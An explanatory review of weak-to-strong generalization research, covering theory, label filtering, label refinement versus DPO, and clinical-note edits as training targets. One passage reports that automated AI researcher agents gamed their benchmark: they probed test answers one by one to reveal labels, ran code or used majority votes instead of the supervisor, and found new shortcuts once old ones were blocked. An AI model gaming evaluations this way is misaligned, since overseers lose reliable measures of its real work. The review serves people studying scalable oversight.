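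Larger students copied fewer of the weak supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to learn them. A large model may find a small model's mistakes hard to predict, and if so, the kind of mistake matters as much as the number. Burns and colleagues tested this with artificial labels that were exactly as accurate as the supervisor's but wrong in different places. Students often kept improving throughout training when the flipped labels were chosen at random, but they quickly learned to copy the errors when the flipped labels were those of the longest questions.

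Systematic errors in the labels harm the student only if the student can learn to predict them, so the same labels could harm one model but not another.

In the most extreme version, the researchers put the supervisor's label into the question by adding text such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" Copying the supervisor then required no skill. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary fine-tuning, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss.

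A student that copies mistakes may still have learned something useful. On some of the language tasks, a simple classifier trained with correct labels on the large model's internal state was right 72% of the time. After the researchers fine-tuned the large model on weak labels, the same kind of classifier was right 78% of the time, compared with 82% for full fine-tuning on correct labels. Fine-tuning on weak labels had made the right answers easier to extract from the model's internal state, although the student's own answers were noticeably less accurate than the classifier's. Maia-2 also had internal knowledge that its output did not use.

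### Two ways in which people differ from small models

Burns and colleagues warn that the experiment may be too optimistic about human supervisors, for two reasons.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" names imitation saliency as one way its experiments differ from training a stronger model on human labels. A language model has read an enormous amount of human writing and is very good at predicting what people will say, including their mistakes. It has had much less practice predicting the mistakes of small language models. A student trained on human labels might therefore learn to give the answer a person would give, because that pattern is easy for it to find. The experiment that put the supervisor's label in the question suggests how badly this could turn out.

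The other is pretraining leakage. The large models had probably seen many of the tasks in some form during pretraining, for instance as science questions answered correctly on an internet forum. The weak labels then only had to bring out something the models had learned from better demonstrators. No such text would exist for a task that no person does well, so the skill might be harder to bring out.

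A small experiment with images avoids leakage. AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that is right 56.6% of the time on a standard test, labelled pictures for DINO, a newer model that had learned from pictures without labels. The student was right 64.2% of the time, against 74.9% with correct labels, for a PGR of 0.42. So a model can have latent capability for a task even if its pretraining included no demonstrations of it. However, the researchers trained only a final layer on top of DINO, and people can still judge image labels.

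When the demonstrators are ordinary people and experts can still do the task better, leakage is hardly a flaw in the experiment, because a model that learns from a hurried worker has also been trained on what experts wrote. The warning about imitation saliency still applies in full, since hurried workers' mistakes are human mistakes.

### What theory adds

Burns and colleagues showed that students often beat their supervisors, but they didn't show why. Work from 2026 has tried to explain this with models simple enough to analyse exactly.

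Pretraining seems to be what makes the difference for language models. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, treat learning a task as finding one direction in a space with very many dimensions. A student that starts in a random direction is almost at right angles to the correct one, and in their setting it can't find its way even with correct labels. Pretraining gives it a start close enough to the right direction for weak labels to pull it closer. After long training, the square of the distance that remains is on average at most about

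$$D_\infty = \frac{7\delta G}{\mu} + \frac{2\phi^2}{\mu^2}$$

where $\mu$ measures how strongly correct labels would pull the student towards the right direction. The first term comes from the randomness of individual training steps ($G$) and shrinks if the steps ($\delta$) are smaller. The second comes from the supervisor's bias, $\phi$, which is how far its systematic errors pull training off course. Neither smaller steps nor more labels reduce this term. Because it limits the square of the distance, doubling the bias makes the term four times as large and doubles the distance it allows.

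Yao and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in real models. They took 154 snapshots of the language model Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B from different points in pretraining, and trained a final layer on each with labels from a much smaller model. The task was to predict which answers people would find more helpful or less harmful. Pythia's first 15 or so snapshots essentially failed to beat the smaller model. Later snapshots became more accurate, until accuracy stopped improving and only fluctuated. This fits the theory, although the experiments covered only reward modelling, and the mathematics replaces pretraining with a much simpler statistical procedure.

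*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) supports the idea that weak labels bring out existing knowledge. It analyses a small network that has learned in pretraining roughly where the pattern for each task lies, but not the exact pattern. Labels from a weaker model that specialises in one task are enough for the network to find that task's pattern, and it retains what it learned about the others. In the paper's comparison, ordinary fine-tuning made the network forget tasks similar to the one it was learning. But the weakly supervised student trained on inputs from the relevant area, while the other trained on inputs from everywhere. Because the inputs differed as well as the labels, the comparison does not show that weak labels are better than correct ones.

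Students can beat their teachers even without pretraining, so pretraining is not the only possible explanation. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) studies a narrow teacher network and a very wide student trained from scratch. The student learns the broad features of the teacher's answers before the fine detail, which contains much of the teacher's error. If training stops in time, the student has learned the useful part and little of the error, but if training continues indefinitely, it ends up reproducing the teacher.

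Oliveira and Paquette also find that the student's error can't be lower than the square of the teacher's, on a scale where a model that has learned nothing has an error of 1. This suggests that weak labels help most when they are already fairly good. A teacher with an error of 0.1 could produce a student with an error of 0.01, but a teacher with an error of 0.9 could at best produce a student with an error of 0.81.

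Both of these networks give the student more capacity than the teacher, and theorists have disagreed about whether the student needs any such advantage. Earlier explanations usually assume that it has one, such as greater capacity, a stronger penalty on complicated solutions, or stopping training early. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that a student can beat its teacher without any of these. Their teacher and student are linear models of the same size that follow the same rule and train until they fit their labels exactly. The student still does better if the number of labels it gets from the teacher is in a middle range.

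A student learns too little from too few labels, but with too many it can reconstruct the teacher completely, including the noise. An intermediate number of labels covers only part of what the teacher has learned, and that part can contain more signal than noise. If the student is also larger than the teacher, either its size or the number of labels can filter out the noise, depending on which is in shorter supply. A capacity advantage is therefore only one way to keep errors out.

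These results are about linear models, not language models. But Zeinalpour and Najafi point out that a large study of language models learning from other models also found that extra labels eventually eliminated the student's advantage. Anyone collecting labels from weak demonstrators should probably check whether adding more labels still helps.

A student can learn more from a less accurate supervisor. Suppose the student can only fit straight lines, and the true relationship is a straight line. One supervisor gives answers that zigzag around the correct line, and another gives a line that is slightly too steep. The second may be more accurate on average, but the student will copy its slope exactly, while the zigzags will mostly disappear. Li and Cai (2026) prove a general version of this for linear students in *Accuracy Is Not Value*. In one of their examples, the supervisors' average squared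 error is 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other.

They also show that unlabelled data isn't always enough to choose between supervisors. They construct two situations that look identical without correct labels. In the first, a student trained by supervisor 1 does worse than supervisor 1, while a student trained by supervisor 2 does better than supervisor 2. In the second, the reverse is true. A few correct labels are needed to tell the situations apart.

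### Using only the labels that look right

If some correct labels are available, they can also help find mistakes in the weak ones. Burns and colleagues tried keeping only the labels that the weak supervisor was most confident about, but this helped only when the labels were very poor, at around 60% accuracy. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, use a better sign of correctness than stated confidence. A trust function is a small network that takes the weak model's internal state just after it has answered and estimates the probability that the answer is right. The researchers train this network on a dataset with correct labels, apply it to the weak model's answers on a different dataset, and train the student on the answers with the highest scores.

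| Task and student | Weak teacher | Student before training | Unfiltered weak labels | Filtered weak labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, Qwen3-14B | 52.6% | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
| Competition maths, Qwen3-8B | 4.3% | 18.9% | 26.0% | 26.6% | 27.4% |
| Chess puzzles, Qwen3-14B | 6.9% | 0% | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.9% |
| Chess puzzles, OLMo2-13B | 28.5% | 0% | 38.3% | 41.5% | 54.5% |

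Filtering helped in all four cases, but by very different amounts, and in the last it closed only a small part of the gap. The general-knowledge figures also show that PGR can overstate the benefit of training. The student was already far better than its teacher before any training, with a PGR of 0.78, and training on unfiltered labels raised this to 0.97. Uzunoğlu and colleagues use a stricter measure, which counts only the improvement over the untrained student. By this measure, the unfiltered labels recovered 87% of the improvement that correct labels would have produced.

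One of the chess students did better with filtered weak labels than with correct ones. Both training sets had the same number of examples, but they contained different puzzles, and the trust function had selected its puzzles from a larger pool. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept the selected puzzles and corrected the 4.7% of labels that the dataset marked as wrong, the score only went from 44.1% to 43.6%, so most of the advantage must have come from which puzzles the student saw. The selected puzzles were easier than average, but that was not the main reason, because a random sample of equally easy puzzles did not help the larger students.

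Correcting the labels made the students slightly worse, perhaps because some of the "wrong" moves were good. The chess engine Stockfish often rated them above the official answer, so part of the weak teacher's apparent error came from the official answers themselves.

The method needs a related task with correct labels, and the scores become less reliable when the task format changes, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. The method would suit a field in which experts have labelled some collections thoroughly and others not at all.

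Filtering still trains the student to copy the answers that remain. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) argues that copying a weaker model directly holds the student to a lower level and damages abilities it already has. It instead compares two weak models, one better at the task than the other, and applies the difference between them to the student's own base model. The student then learns from this adjusted version of itself, so the weak models guide the direction of its improvement without setting the level it should reach.

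### Nine automated researchers

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic had its own models research the problem. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, used a weak supervisor with half a billion parameters and a student with four billion. The main task was again to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 at best. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for a combined 800 hours over five days, at a cost of about $18,000. They proposed their own methods, ran experiments, shared their findings and reached a PGR of 0.97.

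The comparison is somewhat unequal, since the agents had far more working hours and could invent methods. They could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so the test set became part of their practice material. Testing the methods on other tasks is fairer. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking computer code, the latter about twice the best human-tuned result. The researchers adjusted its settings for the new tasks but did not change the method itself. The second-best method had a PGR of 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code.

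One of the discovered methods, EM Posterior, reached 0.78 by estimating how much to trust each label.

1. Before any fine-tuning, the large model compares the two chatbot answers, A and B, several times, with different wordings and with the answers in both orders. The average preference gives a first estimate of the probability that A is better.
2. For each example, the method records how confident the weak supervisor was, how strongly and how consistently the large model preferred one answer, and whether the two models agreed.
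3. From these records, it estimates how often the supervisor would choose A if A were really better, and how often if B were. The estimates differ from example to example. No correct labels are involved: the method looks for the error rates that best explain the labels it has, a problem that the Dawid–Skene method solves for groups of human experts.
4. Bayes' rule combines the first estimate with the supervisor's label to give a new probability that A is better.
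5. The student trains on these probabilities. Its predictions then help to re-estimate the supervisor's error rates, and the method repeats the calculation and the training. It does this twice.

Suppose the large model gives A a 70% chance of being better, but the supervisor chose B. On examples like this one, the supervisor chooses B 80% of the time when B is better and 40% of the time when A is. The new probability for A is

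$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.4}{0.7 \times 0.4 + 0.3 \times 0.8} = 0.54$$

so A remains slightly more likely, despite the label. If the supervisor were more reliable on such examples, choosing B 90% of the time when B is better and only 10% of the time when A is, the probability for A would fall to 0.21 and the label would win. The confidence loss also lets the student overrule its supervisor, but it gives the supervisor the same weight on every example.

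This method works only if the large model's first estimates contain useful information. Wen and colleagues tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system. The best version improved the score by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. They found that the model's initial preferences between answers were too weak to correct many labels, and they suspect that a better way of asking, such as letting the model reason first, would have helped. Anthropic describes the method as the agents' most effective, but the full report calls it one of the best, and its score of 0.78 is well below the top method's 0.97. Nobody has yet reported how the top method performs on a model of that size.

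The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. On mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually correct and told the student to choose it, which made the supervisor unnecessary. On code, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked, or grouped them by which model had written them and learned which groups were usually right. Some trained many copies of a model that differed only in their random settings and kept the one that scored best. Others changed their answer to a single test question and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label.

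Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of this, and the agents found new shortcuts after the researchers blocked the old ones. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified these entries. The shortcuts still matter for the method because several of them got past a check that researchers often rely on. On mathematics and code, tricks that exploited patterns in the data also worked on the harder test questions set aside to catch them, and only an entirely new dataset would have exposed the tricks.

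In a later experiment, Anthropic had a weaker model improve a stronger one directly. Claude Sonnet 5 worked for 60 hours on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its training in good behaviour. After more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on tests for problems such as deception, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5's best solution used just over 2,000 training examples.

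Sonnet 5's role was quite different from a weak supervisor's. It designed the training, and public benchmarks scored the results, so it could discard whatever failed without knowing the right answers. Anthropic also had Opus 4.8 check about 1,600 records of the automated researchers' work across the project, and Opus 4.8 found attempts to cheat in 39.

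## Hurried workers as teachers, and repairing their answers

Written answers can go wrong in more ways than a yes-or-no label or a single chess move. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) tested whether weak-to-strong generalization also occurs with written answers. Their weak teachers were small models and paid workers who had only a minute or two for each answer. They also looked for a way to correct the mistakes a student copies from its teachers, with no further help except from weak judges who pick the better of two answers.

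### Making the teachers unreliable

Most of the experiments used small models as teachers, on three tasks. GSM8K consists of school math word problems, and an answer counts as correct if its final number is right. BIRD requires writing database queries in SQL, and a query counts as correct if running it returns the right result. SaferPaca mixes everyday instructions with harmful requests that the model should refuse. Most of its instructions have no single right response, so another model, GPT-4o, compared each response with a reference response, and the score is a win rate.

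As in Burns and colleagues' experiments, a small model learned from correct answers to half of the training questions, and its answers to the other half served as demonstrations for a larger student. The researchers also trained the same small model as a weak judge that chose between two answers. Each training pair contained a correct answer and a poorer one from an earlier stage of the demonstrator's training.

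The student did better than its demonstrator in all four combinations of task and model size. It did much better still when trained on correct answers, so the weak demonstrations had brought out only part of its capability. On school mathematics, a 7-billion-parameter student that learned from a 2-billion-parameter model solved about 36% of the problems.

### Why comparisons did not correct the student

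Developers normally follow SFT with a second stage of training that uses comparison feedback on the model's own answers. Ye and colleagues used a common method for this stage, direct preference optimisation (DPO). The student writes several answers to each question, the judge picks the better of two, and training makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one. The loss for one comparison is

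$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y_+\mid x)}{p_0(y_+\mid x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(y_-\mid x)}{p_0(y_-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $y_+$ is the chosen answer and $y_-$ is the rejected one. The student's probability for an answer is $p_0$ before this stage, and $p_\theta$ is its current probability. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and the constant $\beta$ controls how far the student moves from where it started.

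Suppose training has doubled the probability of the chosen answer and halved that of the rejected one. If $\beta$ is 3, the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.02, so changing the student further can barely reduce it. If $\beta$ is 0.03, the loss is still 0.67, and further change can reduce it substantially. A larger $\beta$ therefore limits the student's change more tightly.

With the weak judge, DPO produced little or no improvement on any task, and sometimes made the student worse. Ye and colleagues think this is because neither a loose nor a tight limit on how much DPO can change the student works. Under a loose limit, the student learns to satisfy the judge instead of solving the problem, which researchers call overoptimisation. For example, if the judge tends to choose answers with longer workings, the student will write longer and longer workings, whether or not they are right. A tight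 limit prevents this, but it also keeps the student too close to its state after SFT to unlearn the demonstrator's mistakes.

The researchers checked this explanation with a perfect judge, which compared the student's answers with the correct ones. DPO then improved the student, and loose limits worked best. Looser limits became less effective when half the comparisons came from the weak judge. When all the comparisons came from the weak judge, only a narrow range of fairly tight limits helped.

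The setup for these results was fairly favorable to DPO, because the researchers kept only the 15% of comparisons in which the weak judge was most confident. When they used all the judge's comparisons on school mathematics, accuracy after one round was 32% instead of 36%.

They also tried several variants of DPO, some of which allow for wrong comparisons. The table compares two of them with standard DPO and with the researchers' own method, label refinement, on school mathematics.

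| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 35.9% | 35.2% | 34.6% | 34.1% |
| DPO that allows for wrong comparisons (cDPO) | 35.9% | 35.4% | 35.6% | 35.3% |
| DPO on student answers paired with demonstrations (wsDPO) | 36.3% | 36.2% | 35.4% | 34.8% |
| Label refinement | 36.5% | 37.4% | 38.5% | 37.9% |

Methods such as cDPO can help when wrong comparisons occur at random, but the weak judge's mistakes were systematic. Accuracy still fell with wsDPO, even though it compared a student's answer with the original demonstration, as label refinement did. This suggests that the choice of pairs was not the main problem.

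These variants all belong to one family. Ye and colleagues did not test PPO, which trains a separate model to score answers and then trains the student to get high scores. PPO is also prone to overoptimisation, so it might well have the same problem, but that needs its own experiment.

### When preference training on weak answers works

DPO can make good use of weak answers if the comparisons between them are reliable. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 models on pairs of answers that both came from weaker models. Copying the better answer in each pair made the Llama models worse, but learning to prefer it to the other answer made them slightly better.

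The RLHF Book's *from research to practice* reports the same project's results for another student model, Tülu 3 8B, on school mathematics. The better answers came from a model that scores 75.7% on these problems, and the worse ones from a model that scores 44.4%.

| Student and test | Before | After copying the better answers | After learning to prefer them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, average of eight tests | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
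| Llama 3.1 8B, average of eight tests | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |
| Tülu 3 8B, school mathematics | 76.0 | 70.3 | 81.5 |

The student's score fell by nearly six points when it was trained to copy another model, even though that model was almost as good at mathematics. Training the student to prefer that model's answers to much worse ones raised its score by 5.5 points, well above both teachers' scores.

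A simpler experiment by Geng and colleagues shows how this can happen. Llama 3.2 3B normally put about six bold headings in a response. After being trained to copy responses with three headings, it used about four. But after DPO trained it to prefer three headings to two, it used 81, turning almost every word into a heading. When the researchers reversed the preference, it used about one. The model had learned which direction was better and gone far beyond both examples.

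This tendency to overshoot can explain why one study succeeded and the other failed. In the Tülu experiment, Geng and colleagues always preferred the larger model's answer, which was better on average, so going further in that direction helped. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, both answers came from the same student and a judge with systematic errors chose between them, so going further also amplified the judge's errors. Geng and colleagues also found that the training works only if the preferred answers are not much worse than what the student can already produce.

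A small model can be a good judge if it has learned from good comparisons. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a 125-million-parameter model learned from 30% of a set of human comparisons and then acted as the judge for a student about ten times its size. Training the student with more weight on the judge's confident judgements worked better than training it with standard DPO on all the human comparisons.

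### Correcting the demonstrations

Ye and colleagues propose using weak comparisons to correct the demonstrations and then training a new student on them. They call this iterative label refinement. Each round goes as follows:

1. Split the demonstrations into two halves.
2. Fine-tune one copy of the original model on each half.
3. Have each copy answer the questions in the half that it did not train on.
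4. Have the weak judge choose between each new answer and the existing demonstration, skipping pairs that are too similar, such as two solutions with the same final number.
5. Replace the demonstration wherever the judge prefers the new answer, up to a limit of 15% of the demonstrations per round. If the judge prefers more new answers than that, use the ones it is most confident about.
6. Fine-tune a new student, starting again from the original model, on all the demonstrations.

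The questions are split because a model trained on a wrong answer is likely to repeat it. A model that has seen only the other questions has to generalize from what it learned, and this is where students tend to do better than their teachers. Each new student starts from the original model, so it learns only from the current demonstrations and inherits nothing directly from the previous student. After one round, it already differs from the first student much more than a DPO-trained student does.

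The judge doesn't need to be very good. Suppose a share $a$ of the demonstrations and a share $b$ of the new answers are right, and their mistakes are independent. If exactly one of the two answers is right, the judge picks it with probability $j$. Without the 15% limit, the share of right demonstrations after one round would be

$$a' = ab + j\,(a + b - 2ab)$$

If 40% of the demonstrations and 45% of the new answers are right, a judge that is right 60% of the time produces a set that is 47.4% right, better than either source alone. Ye and colleagues say that accuracy will rise as long as the judge is right more than half the time, but this is only guaranteed if the new answers are at least as accurate as the demonstrations. If 60% of the demonstrations and only 40% of the new answers are right, the judge has to be right more than 69% of the time to avoid lowering accuracy.

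On school mathematics, refinement raised the smaller student's accuracy by at most about 2.5 points. It also beat DPO in the other three combinations. The paper's charts show gains of at most about six points for a 70-billion-parameter student on school mathematics, and at most about eight on database queries and SaferPaca.

In mathematics, the larger student gained more than the smaller one, which Ye and colleagues take as a sign that refinement may keep working as models improve. But the larger student's demonstrator and judge were also larger, with 7 billion parameters instead of 2 billion, and either could explain the difference.

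The judge was essential. When the researchers replaced the same share of demonstrations each round without using the judge, the students got worse on every task. They suggest this may be model collapse, in which models deteriorate by training on their own unfiltered output. The result is still surprising, because replacing answers blindly should help if the new ones are more accurate. Perhaps the half-trained copies were no better than the demonstrator on these questions, or their mistakes were easier for the next student to learn. Methods that drop human labels altogether need some other way to avoid this decline.

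With a perfect judge, the corrected demonstrations became about as accurate as a model trained on correct answers. With a weak judge, refinement may be limited. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) proves in a simplified setting that neither refinement nor ordinary training on weak labels can remove all the error. An ideal method would do better but would take too much computation to use.

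Later work has tried other ways to decide which answers to keep. Uzunoğlu and colleagues extended their trust functions into a chain, in which each student becomes the next student's teacher, and found that the gains accumulated. *DE-Venus* (2026) describes methods that reassess weak labels during reinforcement learning, since a label's reliability may change as the student improves. One of these methods, TraPO, uses a small set of correctly labelled examples to see how training normally progresses. It then keeps the unlabelled examples for which training on machine-made labels progresses similarly.

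### A minute or two per answer

Small models may make different mistakes from people, so Ye and colleagues repeated the experiment with online workers. The workers wrote demonstrations for 1,000 everyday instructions, with one to two minutes for each, and were not allowed to look anything up. The student model was Llama 3 70B. In each of two rounds, workers made 1,000 comparisons for refinement and another 1,000 for DPO, at 30 to 60 seconds each. Refinement replaced at most 10% of the demonstrations per round.

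One instruction asked for an explanation of a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees. The worker described it as a natural forest that doesn't appear on maps. The model explained the machine-learning method, and its answer replaced the worker's after the comparison.

In both rounds, workers preferred the model's answer to a person's on more than 20% of the questions, with at least moderate confidence. Ye and colleagues see this as further evidence that students can surpass their teachers. It shows that the model was better on some questions, but not that it was better overall. Workers were also generally more confident when they chose the human answer.

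Workers chose the model's answers less often in the second round. The researchers suggest that these answers may have become too complex to judge quickly, or that the model was not consistently better than people. Another possible reason is that the first round had already replaced some of the worst human answers, so the model's new answers were compared with better ones.

Refinement improved the student faster and more consistently than DPO. DPO improved the student quickly and then levelled off under a loose limit, and improved it slowly under a tight one. The differences were modest, with all win rates between roughly 40% and 50%, and the reference standard was only GPT-4o's judgment. The researchers also collected DPO comparisons for only one setting of $\beta$ and reused them for the others, which may have put the others at a disadvantage.

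The results looked most like those from the earlier experiments that combined weak demonstrations with reliable comparisons. Even hurried workers could apparently tell which of two everyday answers was better. So the human study did not cover the hardest case, in which people can neither do the task nor judge the result.

Time pressure is also different from lack of skill. An expert in a hurry leaves things out and makes slips, many of them random, whereas someone who misunderstands the subject will make the same mistake however long they have. The worker who described a natural forest would probably have done so even with ten more minutes, so the data must include errors from ignorance as well as haste, but the study could not separate them. Ye and colleagues suggest trying harder tasks, such as competition mathematics, to get closer to real gaps in ability.

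### Is judging easier than doing?

Refinement relies on weak judges recognising good answers that they could not have written, which is often realistic. It is easier to pick a name from a list than to recall it, and *The Future of Facts* (2026) describes a similar difference in language models. A model may only have to choose between "true" and "false" to check a fact, but it has to get a whole series of words right to state one.

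*Hard2Verify* (2025) tested this by having three models check the steps of their own solutions to difficult mathematics problems. On all but a few problems, a model judged a larger share of the steps accurately than it had got right when solving the problem. This comparison favours judging, however, because a model that got only 30% of its steps right could score 70% as a judge by calling every step wrong.

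*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) gives firmer support with a proof that the kind of scoring used in DPO can rank right answers above wrong ones even if the model almost never produces a right answer. The probability of producing one need not rise by more than a fixed factor. If that factor is ten, a model that was right once in a million attempts may still be right only once in 100,000. The paper's example is finding a route that visits every point in a network once and returns to the start, which is much harder than checking a proposed route. This is also a reason for caution about DPO, because a student may get better at telling right answers from wrong ones without getting much better at producing right ones.

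Judging an answer is not always easier than writing one, though. If a question has only one right answer, anyone who can produce it can also check a proposed answer by comparing the two. But when there are many right answers, producing one may be easier than checking one, as *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) explains. For example, it is trivial to draw two networks with different structures by giving one more lines than the other, but it can be very hard to tell whether two given networks have the same structure. Similarly, a worker might write a short, correct paragraph about a historical event but miss a subtle mistake in a long, fluent one.

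In Ye and colleagues' experiments with small models, the weak judge was good enough to make the demonstrations steadily more accurate. But the judge had learned from correct answers to half of the training questions, paired with poor answers from a partly trained model. People who supervise work they can't do may have no correct answers to learn from, and the mistakes they need to catch may be much less obvious.

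## Clinicians' notes and edits as training targets

The workers in Ye and colleagues' study wrote poor answers because they were in a hurry or didn't know the subject. Doctors usually know more about their own patients than a model does, yet a model that copies what they write can become less reliable.

Many clinicians now use an ambient scribe, a program that listens to a visit and drafts the note. The clinician then corrects the draft and signs it. These corrections seem ideal as demonstrations because they show what an expert would have written in a real case, and collecting them takes no extra work. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when models learn from such edits.

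### Additions that the model's input did not support

The researchers began with 30,000 anonymised encounters from a scribe that clinicians in more than 50 specialties used between 2023 and 2026. They estimate that over 45% of the edited notes contain at least one ungrounded edit, meaning a change in medical content that nothing in the model's input supports. For example, a doctor might add a test result that may well be correct but that nobody mentioned during the visit.

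The 45.6% estimate is rough. A language model flagged 57% of the notes, and one of the researchers checked 20 encounters by hand and confirmed 80% of them. Multiplying the two percentages gives the estimate. With so few checks, the true figure could easily be anywhere from a third to a half. It could also be higher, because the calculation leaves out ungrounded edits in notes the model did not flag.

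Jeong and colleagues classify edits in three ways:

| Distinction | Example of the first | Example of the second |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical or non-clinical | Replacing "antibiotics" with "vancomycin" | Turning a paragraph into bullet points |
| Grounded or ungrounded | Adding a diagnosis that earlier notes mention | Adding something the patient said off the record |
| Global or personal | Correcting an error that most clinicians would correct | Listing the patient's problems in a preferred order |

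Clinical edits can correct an error, add something missing, cut something inessential, make a statement more specific, or change how certain it sounds.

### Simulated edits to real hospital records

Real edits of this kind are not publicly available, so the researchers built a substitute from MIMIC-III, a public database of anonymised records from a Boston hospital. They used 5,821 admissions, each with a summary of the stay that a clinician wrote at discharge and earlier notes on the patient. Three small models (Gemma-3-4B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B) drafted summaries from the earlier notes. GPT-5.5 then edited each draft in place of a clinician. It first changed the medical content to match the clinician's summary, so every added fact came from something a real clinician had written, and then changed the style to match too.

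Nurse practitioners reviewed 25 of these edits and found all of them reasonable, but the simulated edits differ from those clinicians typically make. They nearly tripled the average length of Qwen's drafts, from 107 words to 305. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) found that real clinicians mostly delete, merge and reframe what the scribe wrote. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) found that they also add hedging more often than they remove it, but changes in certainty made up only about 1% of the simulated editing operations. The simulation probably adds more new facts per note than everyday editing does, so it may overstate the harm from training on raw edits.

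### Closer to the clinicians, further from the records

Jeong and colleagues fine-tuned each model on the edited versions of its own drafts. They then scored its new summaries from 0 to 1 on how closely they matched the clinicians' summaries in medical terms, and from 1 to 5 on how accurately they reflected the earlier notes. For the first score, they removed from the clinicians' summaries any statement the records did not support, so a model could not gain by guessing such details.

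| Model | Match with clinicians, before and after | Accuracy, before and after | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.229, 0.359 | 2.32, 2.14 | −0.18 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.253, 0.380 | 3.39, 1.94 | −1.45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.290, 0.363 | 2.92, 1.95 | −0.97 |

After fine-tuning, all three models wrote summaries that were more like a clinician's but less faithful to the records. Nurse practitioners who compared summaries for 10 admissions also judged the original model's better grounded in the records for eight, and the fine-tuned model's for two.

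The simulated editing can't be the whole explanation, because the same thing happened when the researchers trained the models directly on the clinicians' own summaries. For all three models, all three measures of match with the clinicians improved and all three measures of groundedness fell. *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026) gives similar results for Llama-3.1-8B on another clinical summarisation test. Fine-tuning on clinicians' texts nearly doubled the number of hallucinations, to 57, but also made the summaries more fluent and coherent, which probably makes the invented statements harder to notice.

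### Correct answers that the model cannot work out

The clinicians who wrote the hospital summaries knew things that are not in the MIMIC-III database, which contains mainly intensive-care notes and reports on scans and heart tests. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) explains that these clinicians could read notes from other hospital units and outpatient clinics, and talk to the patient and the care team.

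Suppose the notes given to a model show that a patient had pneumonia but not which antibiotic the patient received. In such cases, 60% of patients received drug A, 30% drug B and 10% drug C, and the clinician's summary always names the right one. A model trained on these summaries will give the three drugs probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. If it always writes the most probable answer, it will name drug A for everyone and be wrong about 40% of patients, even though the clinicians made no mistakes. It would do better to leave the drug out, but none of the clinicians' summaries do that.

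The harm here comes from clinicians knowing things the model can't see, not from a lack of skill. The demonstrations contain no errors for a majority vote to remove, and more of them would only teach the model the 60% more precisely. A clinician who knew the patient better might even be a worse demonstrator, because more of the summary would rest on information the model doesn't have. Jeong and colleagues tested only small models. A larger one might be better at noticing that a detail has no source, but it still couldn't recover a fact that is missing from its input and can't be inferred from it.

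Researchers who train robots and game-playing programs call this problem the imitation gap. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) gives the example of a fruit-picking robot that learns from people but lacks their sense of touch. According to *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020), a student that can't see some of the teacher's information learns to average the teacher's behaviour over it, as the model does with the three drugs.

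A simple experiment by Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *RAIL*, isolates the effect. A program starts in the middle of a grid and has to reach a target in one of the four corners. The teacher can see the target and goes straight to it, but the student can't see it. A student trained to copy the teacher succeeded 24% of the time, about as often as if it had picked one corner at random, because the teacher never needed to search and so never demonstrated how. When the student could also see the target, copying worked every time. A student that couldn't see the target but learned from rewards instead of demonstrations also succeeded every time, because it could learn to search.

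Mammadov and colleagues give a condition under which a student can copy its teacher perfectly:

$$a^T \perp o^T \mid o^S$$

Here $a^T$ is the teacher's action, $o^T$ is what the teacher observes and $o^S$ is what the student observes. The condition holds if, given what the student observes, the rest of what the teacher observes does not help predict the teacher's action. For a hospital summary, what the clinician writes must depend only on the notes the model has.

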